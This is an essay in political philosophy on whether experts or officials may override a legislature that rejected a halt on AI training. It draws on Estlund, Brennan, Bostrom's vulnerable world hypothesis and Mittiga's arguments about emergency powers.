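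Few people have consented to their government, so Estlund asks instead whether they could accept the justification for its power. It has to be acceptable only to the points of view he calls qualified. Someone who objects to a law because he believes his own race should rule doesn't have a qualified point of view, but some people with mistaken beliefs do. Estlund argues that even if the pope knows God's will, it doesn't follow that a government may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

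The advisers who want the halt would have to justify their power by their 10 per cent estimate, but some colleagues with the same training and evidence call that estimate guesswork. On Estlund's view, this objection counts because it isn't crazy or vicious, so the advisers may not override the vote even if their estimate is correct. It would be much easier to disqualify an objection from someone who denied that an asteroid was coming after every observatory had tracked it.

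The vote must also meet a standard, because Estlund's theory requires democracy to do better than chance. Monaghan (2022), in *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism*, thinks this standard is too low. He imagines a barista whose customers all want lattes, and who guesses each order by tossing a coin weighted slightly towards "latte", so that he is right 50.01 per cent of the time. The barista beats chance but hardly knows what his customers want. Monaghan argues that a political procedure this unreliable would give its decisions little legitimacy or none, especially as political mistakes can kill people. His argument counts against relying on the legislature's vote, but the advisers would have to meet the higher standard too.

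### Would a void vote put the experts in charge?

Even if the vote against the halt had no authority because it violated one of these limits, the advisers wouldn't have any either. When a court annuls a will, the estate doesn't go to the neighbour who complained about it. Someone would still have to explain why these experts should decide what happens next, rather than the courts, a new legislature or a rival group of scientists.

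Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, rejects the most promising explanation of why experts would have authority, which is that people would do better by obeying them than by relying on their own judgement. He does so without denying that political experts exist and without using Estlund's acceptability test. For an expert's authority to make up for other people's poor judgement, they have to be able to identify the expert and what he requires of them. If this is as hard as answering the original question, obeying him doesn't help. A patient who can't diagnose an illness can still check a doctor's licence, but in politics, Viehoff argues, people usually have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts, or have reason to obey different ones, so no expert gains authority over the whole country.

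In the case of the halt, for example, the government's scientists disagree, so a legislator deciding which of them to trust has to assess many of the arguments about AI that he needed their help with.

Experts can still hold public office. Viehoff distinguishes the claim that we must obey people because they are experts from the claim that expertise is a reason to appoint them to positions that already have authority. Voters and legislators can consider competence when they fill such positions. A legislature could put scientists in charge of an AI regulator, and companies might then have a duty to obey them because of their office.

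People can also have good reasons to distrust someone who knows more than they do. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund discusses John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Estlund grants that education helps people govern well, but educated people might disproportionately belong to one class or race and share biases that cancel out the benefit. We could correct for class and race by choosing a representative sample of educated people, but they might share some other harmful trait that nobody had thought to measure. Estlund's example is that they might be more sexually frustrated than other people and govern like puritans as a result. AI experts have a more obvious possible source of bias, since many of the people who know most about the newest models work for the companies that build them.

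This objection may also count against democracy, because ordinary voters could share unknown biases too. *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* uses the same reasoning to raise objections to democracy. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that Estlund's objections to epistocracy would rule out every plausible form of government. Estlund admits that his argument doesn't show that everyone should have an equal vote, and says that a defence of equal voting would have to appeal to something like fairness or respect. His argument therefore gives more support to the claim that the advisers lack a right to rule than to the claim that the legislature has one.

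Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, argues for a different right. He thinks people are entitled to have competent people exercise political power over them competently, and that universal suffrage violates this right. He accepts that epistocracy seems to fail Estlund's acceptability test, but thinks it is less unjust than letting everyone vote. If he is right, the halt's supporters could complain that incompetent voters had put them in danger. But Brennan's solution is to restrict voting to sufficiently competent people, not to let officials overrule whichever votes they think are incompetent, and the advisers would have to prove their own competence too.

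Brennan has also proposed a council, chosen for its competence, that could veto legislation. Goldstein, in *Epistocracy and the Commitment Problem*, objects that such a council could make democracy less able to prevent revolution, even if it were fair. He draws on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that elites facing a revolution gave poor people the vote to make a promise to redistribute wealth believable, since elites can't easily break that promise without taking the vote away again. A council whose members want different things from the average voter would weaken the promise, and in Goldstein's model democracy then prevents revolution under fewer conditions. He leaves open how large the effect would be. A veto that covered only dangerous training runs would presumably matter less, unless AI came to produce most of the country's wealth.

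### Doesn't democracy require people to be alive?

Defenders of the halt can reply that equality, fair disagreement and acceptable justifications are valuable only to people who exist. Many supporters of democracy think a majority may not vote to abolish elections, because that would destroy the source of its own authority. Extinction would also end elections, so someone who cares about democratic procedure has a reason to override one vote if that would save all later ones. This is a better argument than insisting that safety matters more than democracy, because it starts from the proceduralist's own values.

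It's very hard to say why democratic procedure should still bind when the danger is known, as with an asteroid that every astronomer can see approaching. If engineers could deflect it and the legislature voted not to let them, a theorist who told them to respect the vote would be defending equality among people who would soon be dead. Few proceduralists would tell them that, and their theories don't require it. Nobody could reasonably dispute that the asteroid exists. On Christiano's theory, survival could outweigh the vote's authority, and on Kolodny's, it could outweigh the complaint about hierarchy.

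In the case of the halt, people disagree about whether respecting the vote would endanger democracy at all. The advisers think they are giving up one vote to protect all future votes, while their critics think they are giving it up for nothing. Democracies use votes to settle questions like how much risk to accept in return for new medicines and jobs when informed people disagree about the risk. The survival argument is therefore much weaker when the estimate of the risk is contested.

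But if every expert dispute protected the legislature's decision, nobody could override it to prevent a new kind of catastrophe. Experts will usually disagree about an unprecedented danger until it happens, and by then it may be too late to vote again. Companies that would lose money from a halt could also pay researchers to keep the disagreement going.

It matters what the experts disagree about. If half of them put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent and the other half at 20, they might all still find it intolerable, and their disagreement wouldn't help justify a legislature's refusal to act. An even split between 10 per cent and practically zero would help justify it. Someone should ask the sceptical advisers what they mean when they call the 10 per cent figure guesswork, because they might mean that the danger is tiny, or that nobody can measure it and it could be even higher.

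Even if they all accepted the 10 per cent figure, they could still doubt that a two-year halt in one country would reduce the risk. So on the facts given, the proceduralist has the better argument. That could change quickly if new evidence convinced the sceptics that the danger was real and that a halt would work.

### If knowing better gave a right to rule, would AI have it?

The scientific advisers' argument could also justify replacing them with an AI. If better judgement gave someone the right to rule, an AI system that predicted the effects of policies better than any person would have a stronger claim than the advisers. It could order the training runs to continue, and the advisers would have to obey. Most people who want a halt because they fear AI wouldn't accept this.

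The advisers could object to rule by an AI because they don't trust its motives, but voters may likewise distrust the advisers' motives, or suspect them of biases that nobody has noticed. The advisers can either accept that a well-motivated AI with better judgement should rule, or agree with Estlund that a right to rule takes more than good judgement.

Accepting an AI's judgement about a fact is different from letting it decide what to do. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) formulates AI Preemptionism, the view that if an AI is a recognised authority on a subject, its users should let its answer replace their own reasoning instead of treating it as one more piece of evidence. Adding their own worse judgement could make them less accurate. Even if this view is right, it only covers what people should believe. A patient could believe everything an AI told her about her tumour and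 still refuse surgery.

Some familiar objections to epistocracy are also weaker against AI, which doesn't have to belong to a social class, for example. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, thinks the most popular objections don't apply to rule by AI. He objects instead that any epistocracy would give a people too little opportunity to achieve anything morally important together. If an AI had abolished slavery, for instance, the country would have had better laws but couldn't have taken much credit for them. This seems a good reason not to let an AI govern permanently. It's a much weaker reason to refuse a single rescue from extinction, because extinction would also end the people's opportunity to achieve anything together.

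Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a more modest arrangement, in which a superintelligent AI has authority over one defined task, such as monitoring existential risks. Humans can override or dismiss it and must regularly renew its authority. Rost assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job. He compares the arrangement with central banks. Legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them, and if one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. But they all depend on legislators being able to judge how well the bank is doing. If an AI were so far ahead of people that they couldn't judge its performance, the checks on it would all weaken together.

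Rost tests the arrangement against six standards and finds structural failures on four. He thinks better institutions might fix two of these failures, by keeping the AI to its task and by limiting the damage if it fails. The other two are harder to fix, because people couldn't follow the AI's reasons and would have no effective way to contest its power.

Rost says the strongest case for AI government is that none of these objections matter if the results are good, but this defence leads to a regress. To check the results, people need some way of measuring them, and the AI may be the only one able to tell whether those measurements capture what people care about. The risk of extinction makes the results even harder to check. If an AI says that its orders prevented a catastrophe, people's survival is poor evidence, because they might have survived anyway. Human advisers who imposed a halt could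 make the same untestable claim. Rost considers only a single AI, however, and acknowledges that several systems with different goals might check one another.

An official might also use a language model to claim that better-informed voters would have supported the halt. Such models can already collect people's opinions in their own words and predict which joint statements they would endorse. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, think that these tools could help people understand one another and find common ground, but warn against using them to make binding decisions. In their view, no single will of the people exists independently of a procedure, so a model cannot discover one. A simulated vote, like a poll, would not give the official authority to impose the halt.

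### What justifies the procedure?

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares letting the people affected by an AI choose its values with leaving the choice to moral experts. Reasonable people disagree about morality, and about whether it has right answers at all, so nobody can justify an AI's rules simply by proving them correct. Giving everyone a say is supposed to provide the missing justification.

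But experts might be able to fill it too. They could use a decision rule that gives each moral theory some weight and chooses the option with the highest expected value across all of them, although they would then have to justify the rule. They might also avoid the problem by ensuring people have a choice of AI systems. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. It doesn't coerce its user if he can easily go to a shop or switch to another assistant. This won't help with the halt, because developers can't opt out of a national ban and nobody can opt out of extinction.

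Democratic procedures also rest on moral assumptions that some of the people affected might reasonably reject, such as that everyone's vote should count equally. If such disagreement means that an AI's values need democratic approval, then the assumptions behind democracy seem to need it too. A vote on them wouldn't help, because someone would first have to decide who could vote and how to count the votes. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem. They don't think it refutes the democratic approach, but they suspect that neither experts nor democratic procedures are enough on their own, and suggest combining them.

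The problem is especially awkward for Waldron, since people disagree about majority rule just as they disagree about justice. Christiano can avoid it by basing democracy on the moral equality of persons, which he defends by argument rather than putting it to a vote. Estlund can avoid it in another way. He imagines a society with no criminal courts, where some people devise a good jury system. He thinks the others would be wrong to refuse to accept its authority, and would be bound by it even if they did. He argues that the same is true of democracy.

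Both answers rely on a moral claim that doesn't depend on everyone's agreement. Defenders of the halt can then add a second such claim, that nobody may gamble with everyone's life. Proceduralists can hardly reject it, since almost anyone would accept it, including the legislators who voted against the halt. But those legislators could say that a small and speculative risk isn't such a gamble, or that the halt wouldn't make anyone safer. Somebody would still have to decide whether they were right.

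## Does a world of dangerous technologies need strong central control?

The halt is one decision about one technology. But if science keeps producing inventions that could kill huge numbers of people, governments may need a standing ability to control them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument for this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent things.

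Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but Szilard couldn't have known that. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

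Szilard couldn't have kept this secret for long, because he would have had to tell other physicists why they shouldn't publish. If the American government had closed every physics department, the expelled students would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. After explosions in a few cities, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, paid informers and executed people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

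### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. The world is in that condition now, and it has three features:

- States can't police people well enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes what they are doing.
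- No reliable mechanism gets states to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives. Plenty of them want money, power or status, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's eight billion people is 1.2 billion. That share is more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined.

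Bostrom's threshold is still far short of extinction. He mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis that concerns only existential catastrophe, but uses the lower threshold because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He thinks even people who are very suspicious of surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

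He calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Four ways to draw a black ball

Bostrom classifies vulnerabilities by what would cause the disaster. In a Type-1 vulnerability ("easy nukes"), destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want to cause it, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", can devastate civilisation. If almost anyone could destroy a city, a few hundred such people would be enough. A germ that could kill billions would also be a Type-1 vulnerability, even if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make it.

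In a "safe first strike" scenario (Type-2a), powerful actors have an incentive to do enormous damage. During the Cold War, both superpowers kept nuclear missiles on submarines, so neither could expect to destroy all the other's weapons in a surprise attack. If submarines had been easy to track, whichever side attacked first might have survived, and fear could have led ordinary leaders to attack.

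In "worse global warming" (Type-2b), a great many people each gain by doing a little damage. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that the world faced warming of 15 or 20 °C, people could have devastated civilisation just by driving cars and heating their homes.

The remaining type, "surprising strangelets" (Type-0), is an accident. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the whole planet into exotic matter. A much smaller surprise actually occurred in 1954, when the American Castle Bravo bomb test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6. Its designers had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. Manhattan Project scientists had earlier calculated whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and they correctly concluded that it would not.

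Bostrom counts a disaster as Type-0 only if the people responsible would have gone ahead even without rivals, because they thought the benefits outweighed the risks. If they went ahead because they feared someone else would do so first, the vulnerability is Type-2a.

### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He thinks the first two would help but couldn't protect the world in general.

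Governments could stop technological development completely only by ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere, which is unrealistic. Bostrom thinks the resulting stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He is more hopeful about slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For example, he thinks researchers should improve the monitoring of disease outbreaks but shouldn't look for ways to enrich uranium with lasers. This approach delays the danger but isn't a permanent solution if defence remains much harder than attack.

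Changing people's motives works poorly against Type-1 vulnerabilities, since one remaining destroyer may be enough. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce this risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many destroyers a new technology would require. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people are willing to cause the disaster, and the number required is equally likely to be in each tenfold range from one to a million (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on). Halving the number of willing people prevents the disaster only if the technology requires more than 500,000 of them, and the chance of that is log 2 ÷ log 1,000,000, or about 5 per cent.

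Motives matter more when only a few governments could cause the disaster. The ability to launch a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. In Type-2b cases, where many people each do a little damage that adds up to disaster, Bostrom guesses that half of the world's population might do the damaging thing to save less than 1 per cent of their income. Even doubling people's altruism would therefore help only in a narrow range of these cases.

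The remaining options are policing to control individuals and global governance to control states. Some vulnerabilities would require both. If one malicious use of an engineered germ could kill billions, every country would have to prevent such use with almost perfect reliability. Bostrom compares a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters terrorists.

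### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon to show what very intensive policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that transmit continuously. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can ask for an explanation or send a police unit or a drone. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and machines monitor the officers. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of all the ways someone could use such a system.

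He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The figure illustrates what could become affordable and is not an estimate for a specific design. AI has since made that cost easier to reach. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic reduction in the money and labour needed for large-scale surveillance.

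Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build a system like this after a black ball appeared. A blogger might explain how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon, leaving hours or days to respond, whereas a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. He therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which is dangerous even if nobody intends to use the system. One safeguard would be to design it to work only with the permission of several independent parties.

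### Is Bostrom recommending this?

Bostrom concludes that there is a *pro tanto* reason (one that other reasons may outweigh) to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not judge whether these changes would be good overall, and he warns that they could help despots or produce a world government that nobody could replace.

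People often report Bostrom as going further. Futurism's *Big Brother*, about a talk he gave on the paper, reported him as arguing that mass government surveillance will be necessary to stop a technology from destroying humanity. That leaves out two conditions, that the urn contains a black ball and that the ball is a technology individuals could use. Bostrom's defenders say that critics who attack his "plan" for global surveillance make the same mistake.

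The critics answer that Bostrom can't expect readers to treat the paper as a mere thought experiment. It appeared in a policy journal and opens with a list of policy implications. One is that a general capacity to deal with easy mass destruction would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". The paper ends by advising people with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes in those areas may be the only general solution. Bostrom also says he will write "almost nothing" about the downsides, on the grounds that they are already well known.

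The defenders are right about what he concludes, but the critics fairly object to how he presents it, because the paper gives detailed reasons for more control and only a short list of reasons against it.

### Which kind of danger is AI?

AI could be dangerous in several of Bostrom's ways, and they call for different controls.

| Danger | Bostrom's type | Whose behaviour has to change | Controls that could help |
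|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals use AI to make weapons of mass destruction | Easy nukes (Type-1) | Anyone who can use the AI | Limits on access to models and materials; surveillance of the public if those fail |
| Developers or states neglect safety to stay ahead | Safe first strike (Type-2a) | A few companies and governments | Enforceable rules for all competitors, including treaties with inspections |
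| Developers wrongly believe that a system is safe | Surprising strangelets (Type-0) | The developers | Testing, limits on deployment, layers of safeguards |
| Businesses and governments gradually stop needing people | Worse global warming (Type-2b) | Most employers and many states | Taxes and regulation |

The scientist Michael Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, worries most about misuse. He thinks superintelligent AI would very likely discover "recipes for ruin", simple and inexpensive technologies that could end humanity. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argued that the fundamental danger is the power such AI would give people, whether or not the AI escaped their control. Safeguards inside a model may not help for long. He cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which found that it could retrain an openly available language model for a few hundred dollars to be far more helpful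 to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus.

This is the only one of the four dangers that gives governments a reason to consider mass surveillance, and even here they could try other measures first. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so people wouldn't need their own machines. An AI company that keeps a model on its own servers can similarly refuse dangerous requests. Surveillance of everyone becomes hard to avoid only if people can run the model at home and make the weapon from ordinary materials.

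In an AI race, by contrast, the dangerous actors are few and easy to find. Bostrom notes that a leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a more reckless rival. States could face a similar choice. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that the leading superpower in an AI race will eventually be able to neutralise its adversaries quickly and with little loss to itself, possibly by disabling their ability to retaliate. A state that believed this about its rival would have a strong incentive to gain that ability first, much as in the safe first strike.

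Watching citizens wouldn't remove that incentive. Bostrom thinks it might even make conflict between states worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. He thinks effective global governance would help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways a world government could arise: one country or coalition could become much more powerful than everyone else combined, or the major powers could agree to stronger institutions. Only the second gives the other countries a say. Rivals might also be able to end a race without a world government, by reassuring one another.

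If the danger is an accident, the developers are the ones who need to be controlled. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) considers three ways to prevent AI from escaping human control. Society could keep AI systems from ever having the abilities and access they would need, which the paper judges implausible given the economic and strategic pressures. It could refuse to deploy a system when disaster seemed imminent, but it may be impossible to tell beforehand when that is. Or it could surround each system with several layers of safeguards and human oversight. None of these requires surveillance of people's homes. A world government wouldn't necessarily help, since its officials could make the same mistake as the developers.

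The halt is meant to prevent an accident or stop a race. If developers would carry on even without competitors, because they think the next models are safe, the danger is an accident. If each would willingly stop as long as the others did, the danger is a race, and a national halt would solve only the domestic part of it. In both cases, inspectors can enforce the halt by visiting large data centres. The High-tech Panopticon addresses a different type of vulnerability, so it is not a reason to support or oppose the halt.

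### Are individuals becoming more dangerous?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making it easier for small groups to do great damage. He had never seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who holds that one person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found AK-47 rifles and nuclear weapons about equal per dollar on an index of theoretical lethality, and no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

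This is good evidence against the idea that individuals grow steadily deadlier, but weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which needs only one exception. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, and they would find it absurd that a spark could burn up their world until they understood enough chemistry to make it happen. Hanson also wrote before AI could give would-be attackers much help. By 2026 Nielsen thought that bioengineering had plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors, though this is his judgement, not the data series Hanson wanted.

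It is also hard to say how probable the hypothesis is, and the strength of Bostrom's argument depends on that probability. Nielsen points out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all the technologies that people might ever develop. Even a cheap doomsday device wouldn't prove that its discovery had been nearly inevitable. The hypothesis doesn't include a date either. Someone could be 90 per cent sure of it but expect the black ball in 300 years, and would then have little reason to build a surveillance system now.

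Hanson's other worry is that extreme cases make bad law. We have to weigh unlikely disasters that more governance would prevent against unlikely disasters that it would cause, and nobody knows how to do this well. He doesn't object to Bostrom looking for new benefits of governance, but thinks someone should look just as hard for new harms, since future technology could create both. Bostrom can agree, because he says he is giving only one side of the argument. But an official who uses Bostrom's side to justify a policy has to consider the other side too.

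### Could we find the black balls, or the people who would use them?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković says he thinks Bostrom takes the urn metaphor too literally. Technologies depend on one another, so researchers could map which inventions lead to which and identify dangerous ones before anybody makes them. A mechanic who knows how a car's parts fit together can likewise fix it without replacing every part or monitoring all of them continuously. With a good enough map, governments could prevent particular dangerous inventions and would have less need to watch everyone.

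Ćirković admits that the map would be extremely complex, but replies that experts have often called things impossible shortly before someone did them. This shows only that the project might succeed. A detailed map might also help the wrong people, since Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself spread dangerous information. Such a map looks more promising for AI than for germs. Developers can test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and can publish that it failed without necessarily teaching anyone how to build a weapon.

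Ćirković also proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism, which he thinks radicalises many of the people in that group. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, oppressive surveillance could radicalise some of the people it is meant to catch. But a novel is poor evidence of how often this happens. And if halving the apocalyptic residual would lower the risk only slightly, doubling it should raise the risk only slightly. Opposing totalitarianism is a good idea for other reasons, but it probably can't replace policing where a single person could kill billions.

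### Can an open society protect itself?

Defenders of open societies go further. They argue that vaccines, protective equipment and better ventilation can protect people from an engineered virus without surveillance, and that a society in which many researchers work freely may find such defences sooner. A government that controlled all research could suppress a defence by mistake, or because it threatened people in power. A state with the power to prevent a catastrophe might also not use it, just as many governments still subsidise fossil fuels when they could stop.

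Part of the reply is that this assumes a defence exists. If vaccines could reliably stop a virus, the virus wouldn't be a black ball. Even when a defence exists, an attacker may need to succeed only once, while the defence has to reach everyone in time. Nielsen observes that new defences often depend on institutions, which change more slowly than technology. He compares this to fire, which people protect themselves from with fire-resistant materials, building codes, alarms and fire brigades, rather than by trying to make matches safe. By 2014 the United States was spending over $300 billion a year on these measures. He thinks societies may have to protect themselves from future technologies in a similar way, and that much of this work won't be profitable for companies.

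Nielsen accepts that surveillance is often part of safety, but wants systems that don't depend on trusting whoever runs them. Encryption could let a company check a DNA order for dangerous sequences without reading the rest of it, and nuclear inspectors could verify a warhead without learning its design. He calls the general goal "provably beneficial surveillance" and says nobody yet knows how to achieve it. A narrow version for AI seems more feasible than a general one, because inspectors would need to know how much computing a data centre was doing but wouldn't need to monitor its engineers' private conversations.

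### Strong control and undemocratic control

Control is strong if it reliably stops people or states from doing what it forbids. Whether it is democratic depends on who authorises it and who can end it. A parliament could vote to put cameras everywhere, and a military junta might be unable to police its own capital. Bostrom expects that after a few cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. That would be a terrible injustice, but it wouldn't bypass the voters. He also suggests a version of the Panopticon in which a hundred randomly chosen citizens watch each suspicious video and vote on whether to send it to the authorities.

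Bostrom's argument for preventive policing relies on broad agreement. It supports an ability to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of, such as blowing up a city. The argument would not justify officials imposing the halt after the legislature had rejected it, because they would be suppressing something that an elected majority had decided to allow.

People who favor bypassing democratic procedure could find more support in what Bostrom says about global governance. He writes that the necessary capacity need not work by "only fully legitimate means", and that in theory one superpower strong enough to impose its will on everyone would suffice. But he argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis alone gives no reason to prefer one route over another. A treaty ratified by elected legislatures would work equally well, provided that states complied. People who also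 care about legitimacy therefore have a reason to choose the treaty.

Strong control does conflict with democracy if the danger is permanent, because democratic control is control that voters can end. If anyone could make a bomb from glass and a battery, and no defence were possible, several cities might be destroyed if a legislature switched off surveillance for a month. Someone could argue that voters must never have that option. This is a serious argument for putting some controls beyond the reach of ordinary majorities, but it applies only to a lasting vulnerability that individuals could exploit immediately. It doesn't apply to a two-year halt, which its supporters already expect to end.

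Bostrom's argument leads to an undemocratic conclusion only if one adds high-stakes instrumentalism and the empirical premises that legislatures and treaties would be too slow and that someone acting without authorisation would do better. Overriding the vote on the halt requires the same kind of empirical premises.

Bostrom offers some support for the premise about legislatures and treaties, though he doesn't set out to defend any of the premises. He points out that decades of fear during the Cold War produced only limited disarmament, and that without an unmistakable disaster the will to act may never appear. Secrecy can also prevent voters from making an informed decision. In the easy-nukes story, the government couldn't explain why it was closing the physics departments without telling people how to build the bomb. The advisers who want to halt AI training, however, can explain the danger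 openly.

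## Do emergency powers fit a danger that is only forecast?

Officials who wanted to impose the halt after the legislature had rejected it would probably declare an emergency rather than claim that experts have a right to rule. Most democracies give their governments emergency powers to temporarily suspend ordinary legal or democratic limits in response to a grave threat, and hardly anyone objects when a governor orders an evacuation without a vote. But the governor can usually point to a danger that is already present, such as a fire, while the advisers who want the halt have only a forecast.

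The political theorist Ross Mittiga has defended using emergency powers against a danger that develops over decades. He writes about climate change, but his argument can also apply to the halt.

### Living and living well

*Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (Mittiga, 2021) divides legitimacy into two levels. A government has foundational legitimacy if it keeps its citizens safe and can continue to do so. Keeping them safe includes securing food and water, preventing avoidable catastrophes and fighting off invaders. Foundational legitimacy therefore depends partly on forecasts, because the government of a peaceful, well-fed country may already lack it if it is undermining the country's future security.

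A government has contingent legitimacy if it uses its power in ways that its subjects can accept. Mittiga calls these standards of acceptability contingent because they vary between societies and because governments suspend even the most widely shared ones in emergencies. People in rich countries now expect elections and individual rights, whereas the royalist Robert Filmer thought that rulers had to trace their descent from Adam. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's imprisonment, during the American Civil War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, democracies postponed elections and restricted people's movements, often without losing their basic legitimacy.

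Normally a government can satisfy both standards. When it can't, Mittiga thinks safety takes priority. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who called order and safety the "first" question of politics because a society has to solve it before any others. Foundational legitimacy is about survival, and people have to survive before they can live well, which is what contingent legitimacy is about.

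Mittiga's argument resembles the claim that democratic procedure is valuable only to people who exist, but he also concludes that a government that fails to protect its citizens becomes illegitimate, however democratic it is. His argument covers democratic refusals to act as well as delays. He asks what should happen if a majority votes not to deal with an emerging existential threat, and suggests that governments might justifiably create institutions that could overturn referendums against carbon taxes.

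He limits emergency powers with three tests, which he adapts from work on just war and political violence:

- **Necessity:** no other viable option would deal with the crisis at the speed and scale required.
- **Success:** the powers have a reasonable chance of overcoming the crisis.
- **Proportionality:** the government uses them only as far as the crisis requires, and only in the relevant areas of policy.

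The government also must not be the source of the danger. In 2019 Chile's government used soldiers and curfews against protests over a metro fare increase. Mittiga thinks this couldn't have been legitimate, because the government was causing much of the threat through its violence and could have calmed the situation by other means.

Mittiga says his argument is a warning, not an endorsement. He argues that people who dislike authoritarian power should prevent emergencies that only such power could resolve, and that governments should use democratic means wherever those would work. He also denies that good climate policy is enough to make a fully authoritarian regime like China's legitimate. But an official who believes the three tests are met can still treat the warning as permission to coerce. That permission would not establish that citizens have a duty to obey, a question Mittiga leaves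 aside.

### How much danger is too much?

In a review of Mittiga's 2024 book *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, Brinkmann (2025) doubts that the two levels of legitimacy can be kept apart. Every society lives with some crime, disorder and danger. How much is tolerable seems to depend on what citizens can accept, which is a question of contingent legitimacy. If so, an official can't first establish that a government has failed to keep people safe and only then ask what citizens find acceptable.

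This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use Mittiga's argument to impose the halt. The legislators weighed the danger and decided to accept it. An official who says they failed in their basic duty is replacing their judgement about tolerable risk with his own. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a related point about AI in defence, that any threshold for acceptable risk depends on value judgements, and that technologists who assess the risk can end up making those judgements for the public.

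Mittiga can reply that some dangers are intolerable by anyone's standards. His book is about what he calls political catastrophe, in which scarcity is so extreme that people can meet their basic needs only by preventing others from meeting theirs. Brinkmann finds it plausible that ordinary morality no longer applies in such conditions, and that even a plausible threat of them permits large departures from it. But he thinks the argument is weaker when the threat is less severe. A patient who will soon die horribly unless he changes his habits should obviously change them, but one who only faces a lower quality of life may reasonably decide that some risks are worth taking.

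Extinction is even worse than political catastrophe, so Mittiga's reasoning easily applies to it if the danger is clear. But the government's advisers disagree about the danger from AI.

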